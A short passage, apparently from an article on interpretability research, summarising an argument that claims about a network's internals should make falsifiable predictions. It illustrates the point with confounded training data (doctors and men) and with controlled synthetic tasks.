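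In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine training data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. If a neuron responds to these people, the data can't show whether it detects doctors or men. To find out, a researcher has to test the network on a female doctor or a man with another job. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a network's internals should make predictions that such tests could prove wrong.

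The prompts with two repeated names were a test of this kind, and the simple algorithm failed it. In the two-fact task, the researchers could tell where to look for failures because they had made all the data and knew exactly which facts had never come second in a combination. It is much harder to know which combinations are missing from the large amounts of ordinary text used to train a language model.
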